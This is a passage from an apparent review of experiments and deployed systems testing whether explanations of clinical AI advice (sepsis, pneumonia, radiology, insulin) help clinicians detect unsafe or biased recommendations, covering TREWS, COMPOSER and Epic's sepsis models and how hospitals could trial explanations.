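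In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with MIMIC-IV data and asked 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients each. The clinicians got no advice for the first patient and a plain recommendation for the second. For the third, they also saw a SHAP chart. For the fourth, they saw a chart of five possible treatments that showed the model's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it. In all four cases, the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

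The clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the SHAP chart, and said it made them more confident. But they chose the recommended treatment in about 10 of 24 decisions (42%) when the advice included an explanation, and in the same number when it didn't. Without any advice, their choices matched the recommendation in about 8 of 24 decisions (33%).

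The explanations raised the ratings without changing agreement, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The displays also appeared in a fixed order, so clinicians had more practice with the system by the time they saw an explanation, which could have affected both their ratings and their decisions.

The clinicians' comments are more informative than the percentages. Seven ignored the advice in every case, and two accepted at least part of it every time. Three either followed a recommendation completely or dismissed it. The other twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor. One doctor didn't object to a small dose of noradrenaline but would have given fluids first and waited a couple of hours, which a simple count of agreement would record as a rejection.

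Sometimes the explanation led clinicians to reject the advice. One did so because they could not see why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, would favour fluids over vasopressors. The SHAP chart could not have explained this, because it only showed how the model had assigned the patient to a state. Clinicians also rated the cases as harder with the treatment chart than with no advice, perhaps because the chart gave them more to consider.

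### Unsafe advice on a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would catch dangerous advice, which neither of these experiments did. The study put 38 ICU physicians on a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline, then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation and prescribed again.

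The researchers had invented the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs. After each case, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if it were about to take effect automatically.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives a 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion without stopping the recommendation. The 29% doesn't count such requests, so the fair comparison is between 83% and 29%. Physicians asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations. They let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through, and in about six of those cases they didn't ask for help.

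This is reassuring about gross errors, but detection would probably be worse on a real shift. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and physicians knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively. Being asked each time whether to stop the advice may also have made them more suspicious.

Unsafe advice could still influence physicians' prescriptions. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe recommendations were much further from their original doses. Physicians who asked for help tended to change their doses the most. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse also argued for letting the recommendation go ahead, and two physicians, both junior, gave in.

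Every recommendation came with explanations, so these results don't show whether the explanations helped. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for indirect evidence by tracking the physicians' eyes. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, they analysed data from the 19 physicians for whom the tracking worked. If physicians used explanations to check suspicious advice, they should have looked at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

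| Average number of fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 | 962 | 37% |
| Explanations | 75 | 94 | 25% |

A fixation is a moment when the gaze rests on one spot. The increase for the whole screen was statistically significant, but the increase for the explanations was not. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not appear to protect physicians from unsafe advice. They acknowledge, however, that the sample was too small to detect a difference in attention to the explanations, so the result does not rule out an increase.

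A bigger problem with the design is that each patient had a single set of explanations, which accompanied both the safe and the unsafe recommendation. Physicians who read them more closely could not have learned what was wrong with the unsafe recommendation, except perhaps by noticing that the explanations didn't fit the dose. The study suggests that physicians can recognise an extreme dose from the dose itself, but it doesn't show whether a faithful explanation would help them catch a subtler mistake.

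These physicians rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, much higher than in the earlier prescribing experiment. Again, the ratings predicted behaviour poorly, because physicians who found a type of explanation more useful did not look at it more.

### Models with a planted bias

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested subtler errors in a task with correct answers. The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked on US hospital wards, not specifically in intensive care. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

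In the experiment described in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, each participant saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, so the design isolates the effect of the explanation.

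Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed participants' performance far more than the standard model helped it. With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have done anything from slightly increasing the harm to preventing more than half of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than this interval supports. The interval does make it very unlikely that the heat maps prevented all of the harm.

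If these averages held elsewhere, unexplained predictions would reduce overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of them had this kind of bias. With heat maps, the threshold would be about a third. Both figures are rough, but they illustrate how much an explanation's value depends on how often the model fails.

For patients over 80, the heat maps could highlight areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. To benefit from this warning, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was using it as a sign of age, and then disregard the prediction. A faithful explanation can fail at any of these steps. As Jabbour explained, the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating".

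Explanations based on laboratory values might do better, as Cinà and colleagues argued, but trials that plant a similar bias in a model of bedside measurements are hard to find. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) describes a study that tested whether 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians could understand SHAP values for a sepsis tool and asked how useful they found them. Clinicians who understand the values might still miss a model's mistakes, so the next step would be to test whether they catch them.

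### Radiology and insulin dosing

The most positive recent result comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, by then an old language model:

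| Output | Accuracy of the advice | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

In the list, the first and last columns of figures refer to the diagnosis at the top. The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

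Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw a plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. The table doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a plain answer. They followed it much less often with the reasoning than with the list, but that may mean the list was harmful, since a doctor who sees five possibilities may stop looking for others.

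The groups also got different advice. GPT-4 gave one more correct answer in 20 when asked to reason step by step, which could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained in a regression that adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct. But it was not significant when the researchers compared only cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong. That comparison leaves out the cases in which the outputs differed most, so it may miss a real benefit. The trial is good evidence that the format of AI advice matters, but weaker evidence that explanations help doctors catch mistakes.

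He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, kept the advice the same. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They first worked alone, then with a recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation, with at least a week between rounds. Three specialists had agreed on a reference dose for each case:

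| Information | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Record and recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Record, dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation reduced the average error by almost as much as the recommendation had, but this reduction was not statistically significant. Clinicians always saw the explanation last, after they had already seen the same patients twice, so they may have remembered some patients despite the gap.

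The explanations were unusual because the researchers had adjusted them to fit medical knowledge. In one case, according to the original explanation, a reduced insulin dose and rising blood glucose had together lowered the model's recommendation. The researchers considered this wrong, since rising glucose calls for more insulin, and added a rule that reversed the sign in the explanation. But if the model had responded that way, the original explanation was faithful, and the correction hid a fault in the model. Clinicians would find the corrected explanation more plausible and be less likely to notice the fault.

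In ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the explanation with a scrambled one without telling the clinicians. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who rightly became less confident on seeing a nonsensical explanation would score lower.

Two other experiments tested whether explanations add anything to a model's advice. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the model. The last increase was not significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants diagnosed throat infections remotely.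 Those who saw explanations detected about as many infections as those who saw figures on the model's performance, with average sensitivities of 0.60 to 0.62 in all groups. This fits London's view that evidence of accuracy can serve much of the purpose people expect explanations to serve.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from studies that don't isolate the explanation. The experiments on sepsis prescribing, respiratory failure, insulin and brain scans all compared the same advice with and without an explanation, and none found a clear benefit from adding it. In the three that had a correct or reference answer, average results were slightly better with the explanation. A small benefit could be real, but it would be hard to confirm. Even with 457 clinicians, the study by Jabbour and colleagues had a margin of error of about 5 points, so studies with 8 or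 35 participants had little chance of detecting an improvement of 1 or 2 points.

The study by Sivaraman and colleagues included the same comparison but showed the displays in a fixed order, which weakens the comparison. In the radiology trial, the quality of the advice varied along with the explanation. In the simulated ward study, all participants always had explanations.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. A radiologist can check each step of an argument against the scan, but a doctor treating sepsis often wants information that isn't in the record, and an explanation based on past measurements can't provide it. In the think-aloud study, eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would next examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help.

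Explanations also differ in what they explain. The explanations in both sepsis prescribing studies left out the reasons for the dose, so it isn't surprising that they persuaded few doctors. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations of the features in a particular image improved accuracy more than explanations based on typical examples. The experiments rarely report whether their explanations were faithful to the model, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result is due to explanations in general or to unfaithful ones.

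The errors planted in these experiments differ in how easy they are to notice. Clinicians can recognise an extreme dose of noradrenaline as wrong without any explanation. A high probability of pneumonia in an 85-year-old looks reasonable, so clinicians are more likely to over-rely on the AI when that prediction is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem, and another in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice on psychiatric medication.

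The way a system presents its advice can reduce this risk. Buçinca and colleagues found that users often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface prompted them to think the case through. Physicians in the simulated ward had a similar prompt, because they committed to a dose before they saw the recommendation. This may partly explain why they caught most of the unsafe recommendations.

The evidence on experience is mixed. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study, explanations helped less experienced clinicians most, and in the insulin study only juniors improved significantly. But among the 86 ICU doctors, years of experience had little or no relation to how closely they followed the model. These findings are compatible, since junior doctors can follow advice no more often than senior ones and still gain more from it. The experience labels also differ between studies. The "senior" clinicians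 in the insulin study had only about four to six years of experience, while the median in the prescribing experiment was 11 years.

On the simulated ward, junior physicians asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. Some of these requests followed unsafe advice that the physician had not stopped. Physicians in online experiments usually have no colleague to ask, so these experiments may overestimate the harm wrong advice would do on a well-staffed unit.

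## Explanations in prediction systems used on hospital wards

Clinicians in experiments know that researchers want them to consider the explanation, but on a real ward it is a small part of a busy screen, and staff may never look at it. Evidence from live systems is therefore valuable, but few intensive care models have been put into use.

### How many intensive care models reach patients

Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies of AI for adult ICUs from July 2020 to June 2024. They graded each study on a nine-level scale of readiness adapted from NASA:

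| Stage | Level | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Idea, prototype or model development | 1–4 | 936 |
| Validation in a new setting | 5 | 302 |
| Live test without showing staff the results | 6 | 5 |
| Test of whether the model fits into daily work | 7 | 5 |
| Test of the model's effectiveness in care | 8 | 15 |
| Routine clinical use | 9 | 0 |

Only 25 studies (2%) put a model into a clinical setting. That share rose from 1% in 2020 to 3% in 2024, while the share that validated a model in a new setting but did not deploy it rose from 14% to 34%.

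About a third of the studies at level 5 or below predicted death, but none of the 25 studies above that level did. Just over half of those 25 analysed images or videos. Much of the research on explaining ICU models therefore concerns predicting death, a task that these researchers didn't take to the bedside.

Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, found a similar pattern in 34 systematic reviews. They rated 29 reviews as covering only offline prototypes, two as showing technical integration into hospital systems, three as showing supervised use and none as showing routine use. The confirmation is only partly independent because the reviews often cite the same studies.

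Both counts probably understate how much intensive care units use AI. Berkhout and colleagues excluded models designed for use beyond the ICU, such as hospital-wide sepsis alarms. Hospitals can also use a vendor's model without publishing anything about it. The best evidence on explanations in deployed systems comes from these sepsis alarms, although much of it concerns emergency departments and general wards.

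### TREWS and its starred measurements

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) predicts sepsis from a patient's history and measurements over time. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a machine learning model that discovers several types of sepsis in past records. The description doesn't mention an encoder or a latent code.

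When TREWS raises an alert, its page lists the measurements in the model with their values and puts a star beside the most important ones. The software chooses the stars by occlusion, replacing each value with the population average and ranking the values by how much the risk changes. The page doesn't show the ranking. Because only the size of the change counts, a star could mark a value that lowered the risk. Two measurements that carry much the same information might both go without a star, which is a known weakness of occlusion.

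The page also asks the doctor or other prescriber to confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it. Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues contrast this with typical systems, whose users respond to 6–45% of alerts. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. They could enter an evaluation without looking at the stars, so the 89% figure does not show how many looked at them.

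Patients with sepsis had 18.7% lower mortality when a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The researchers adjusted for other differences but described the result as an association. A late response might mean the team was overwhelmed, which could harm patients with or without an alert.

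Bayesian Health, founded by TREWS researcher Suchi Saria, now sells a sepsis monitor and cites the TREWS results as evidence for it. The company announced the monitor's FDA clearance in May 2026 (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). In September, it announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device (Bayesian Health, 2026).

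### What TREWS users said about trust

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a community hospital where TREWS had replaced a rule-based sepsis alert. Eight of the 20 worked in critical care, and all had used TREWS for at least six months.

None of the clinicians fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. The display may have encouraged this mistake, since a starred lactate looks much like a lactate above a limit. The clinicians didn't think understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to explore features such as the importance of each measurement.

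The clinicians trusted TREWS mostly for other reasons. They had seen how it behaved with different patients, and many used it because a colleague or department head recommended it. They valued studies of its performance, and one emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those studies were like the physician's own. They could also ask the developers questions and request changes to the display and the sensitivity of the alerts.

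These answers support the view that tested accuracy matters more to users than explanations, but the circumstances favoured this finding. The interviewees had kept using one well-liked system, and the interviewers were familiar with that system. TREWS also raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so clinicians could usually check the alert by examining the patient.

Explanations might matter more for earlier alerts, because a doctor has less to check at the bedside. Bayesian Health, for example, promotes its monitor as a way to find patients who "don't yet look sick". When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared, the suggestions included trial evidence and having dismissed an alert for a patient who turned out to have sepsis.

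### COMPOSER, a live system with a latent code

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis. An encoder compresses the patient's data into a latent code of 40 numbers, and a second network estimates the risk of sepsis from that code (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*).

The designers tried to stop the model from learning how often staff test a patient. Before the encoder, a layer shrinks each measurement towards the average as it gets older. The multiplier is

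f = 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × δ / 24))]

Here δ is the age of the measurement in hours, and α is a parameter learned for each variable during training. With α = 1, a new result keeps its full weight and a day-old result keeps 54% of it.

COMPOSER also uses the latent code to decide when not to make a prediction. The software stores codes from past patients in two sets, one with sepsis and one without, and uses cosines to measure how similar a new patient's code is to the stored ones. It then calculates

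p = number of stored codes at least as unusual as the new one / number of stored codes

If a set has 1,000 codes and 30 are at least as unusual as the new one, p is 0.03. When p is 0.05 or less for both sets, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. Nobody can say what the 40 numbers represent, but the check still works because it relies on cosines, which wouldn't change if all the codes were rotated together.

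In tests on past records, COMPOSER labelled about 20% of the hourly predictions for patients without sepsis as indeterminate, and 8% of those for patients with sepsis. It raised 77–85% fewer false alarms than the comparison models, though those models also lacked COMPOSER's other features. The label shows staff that the model may be unreliable for a patient, which an attribution doesn't, but it doesn't show what is unusual about the patient. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score.

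*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) examined the use of the COMPOSER model in two emergency departments in San Diego. Nurses saw an alert with the model's top reasons. They could respond that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way or that they would notify a doctor immediately. They chose to notify a doctor for about 55% of alerts and closed 5.9% without responding. Nurses each got an average of 1.65 alerts a month, which gave them little practice in reading the reasons.

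The top reasons for a prediction come from relevance scores, which trace the predicted risk back through the network to its inputs. On past records, the highest-scoring variables included temperature, white blood cell count and heart rate. This makes the explanations plausible but doesn't test whether they are faithful to how the network computes the risk.

### Did COMPOSER save lives?

Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before COMPOSER went live to 1,152 from the five months afterwards. Mortality was 9.5% with COMPOSER, while a statistical model predicted 11.4% without it (95% confidence interval 9.8% to 13.0%). They estimate that 22 more patients survived.

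Actual mortality before COMPOSER was 10.3%, so more than half of the 1.9-point improvement depends on a prediction that mortality would have risen without it. Some rise was likely, because the five months included winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse. But the earlier data covered less than two years, so the prediction was based on little information about normal winters. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

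The definition of sepsis could also have affected the result. Patients counted as having sepsis only if they had a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics and signs of organ dysfunction. An alert that led doctors to treat a larger number of mild cases would add patients who were likely to survive to the sepsis group. The departments recorded about 7.2 patients with sepsis a day before COMPOSER and 7.9 afterwards. If all the extra patients had survived, that alone would have lowered mortality from 10.3% to about 9.3%. This is an extreme assumption, and winter infections may explain the increase in patients. Typical lactate levels and organ failure scores were the same in both periods, which is evidence against a large shift towards milder cases.

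Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics explain the benefit. After adjustment, patients got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when nurses chose to notify a doctor than when they closed the alert without responding. But the difference was almost as large, 19 hours, when nurses answered that treatment was already under way, and in those cases the alert hadn't prompted the treatment. Much of the association may reflect that staff treat sepsis sooner when it is easy to recognise.

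### Epic's model and other systems

Many hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a health-record software company. The model's original version was a logistic regression, which has no latent code. Shashikumar and colleagues compared its alerts with COMPOSER's on ICU records from San Diego. By their figures, a 20-bed unit would get about 2.6 false alarms an hour from Epic's model and 0.6 from COMPOSER. With that many false alarms, staff might stop reading the alerts, however good the explanations were.

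Boussina and colleagues describe a University of Michigan evaluation in which Epic's model performed much worse than the company had reported, and a small randomised study at one hospital in which patients in the model group spent more days alive and out of hospital. Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024), in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, interviewed doctors and nurses about the system because earlier research had concentrated on its accuracy and neglected its users.

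Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system at Duke University Hospital, checks emergency patients for sepsis every five minutes. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits it with better compliance with treatment standards, but the paper's percentages can't show an improvement because they date from before the system went live.

Other tools, such as the Sepsis ImmunoScore, estimate a patient's risk once a clinician suspects an infection, so they don't raise alarms. *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Bhargava and colleagues of a tool for such patients. The tool identified sepsis and predicted outcomes accurately, but this doesn't show that using it improves care.

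### Why the explanations can't take the credit

Nurses in San Diego began receiving the alert and the model's reasons on the same day. The hospital had already surveyed them, held training sessions and revised the alert in response to their comments, and it gave them regular feedback afterwards. Any of these changes could have made staff more attentive to sepsis. Even if the whole fall in mortality was real, an alert without reasons might have produced the same fall.

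TREWS also came with training, developer support and a new page for ordering treatment. The mortality analysis compared patients by how quickly a clinician confirmed the alert, and the starred measurements were available for both groups. Clinicians who confirmed an alert may have looked at those measurements, but they had also decided that the patient had sepsis, which is reason enough to treat sooner.

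Boussina and colleagues describe a trial with 142 patients in which a sepsis algorithm reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) reports a larger trial, which randomised clusters rather than individual patients. Such trials can show whether a warning system helps, but if every alert includes an explanation, randomising the alert cannot show what the explanation adds.

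### What a hospital could log or randomise

A hospital could start by logging whether the explanation appeared on the screen, whether anyone opened it and for how long, and what the clinician did next. If almost nobody opens the explanations, they can't be responsible for much of the system's benefit. If patients do better when someone opens them, the logs still don't prove that the explanations helped, because staff may read them when they have more time.

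To measure the effect of the stars, the software could show the same list of measurements with stars for a random half of alerts and without stars for the rest. The training and the alert threshold would also stay the same. Clinicians who see both versions might remember what the stars usually mark, so randomising by clinician or ward could work better, though it would require more alerts.

Mortality would be an impractical outcome for this trial. If the explanations reduced deaths among patients with sepsis from 9.5% to 9.0%, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 105,000 patients, or 36 years at the rate of the San Diego departments. Detecting an increase from 73% to 78% in the share of alerts that receive a response within three hours would take about 2,300 individually randomised alerts. The five TREWS hospitals produced that many in less than two months.

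Faster responses to sepsis alerts would not be enough to show that explanations help, because explanations could also lead clinicians to accept more false alarms. A trial comparing alerts with and without explanations should count how often clinicians confirm alerts for patients who have sepsis and dismiss alerts for those who don't. Doctors who don't know which version the clinicians saw could review the records to decide who had sepsis. They shouldn't count antibiotics given after the alert as evidence of sepsis, since the explanation may have influenced that treatment.
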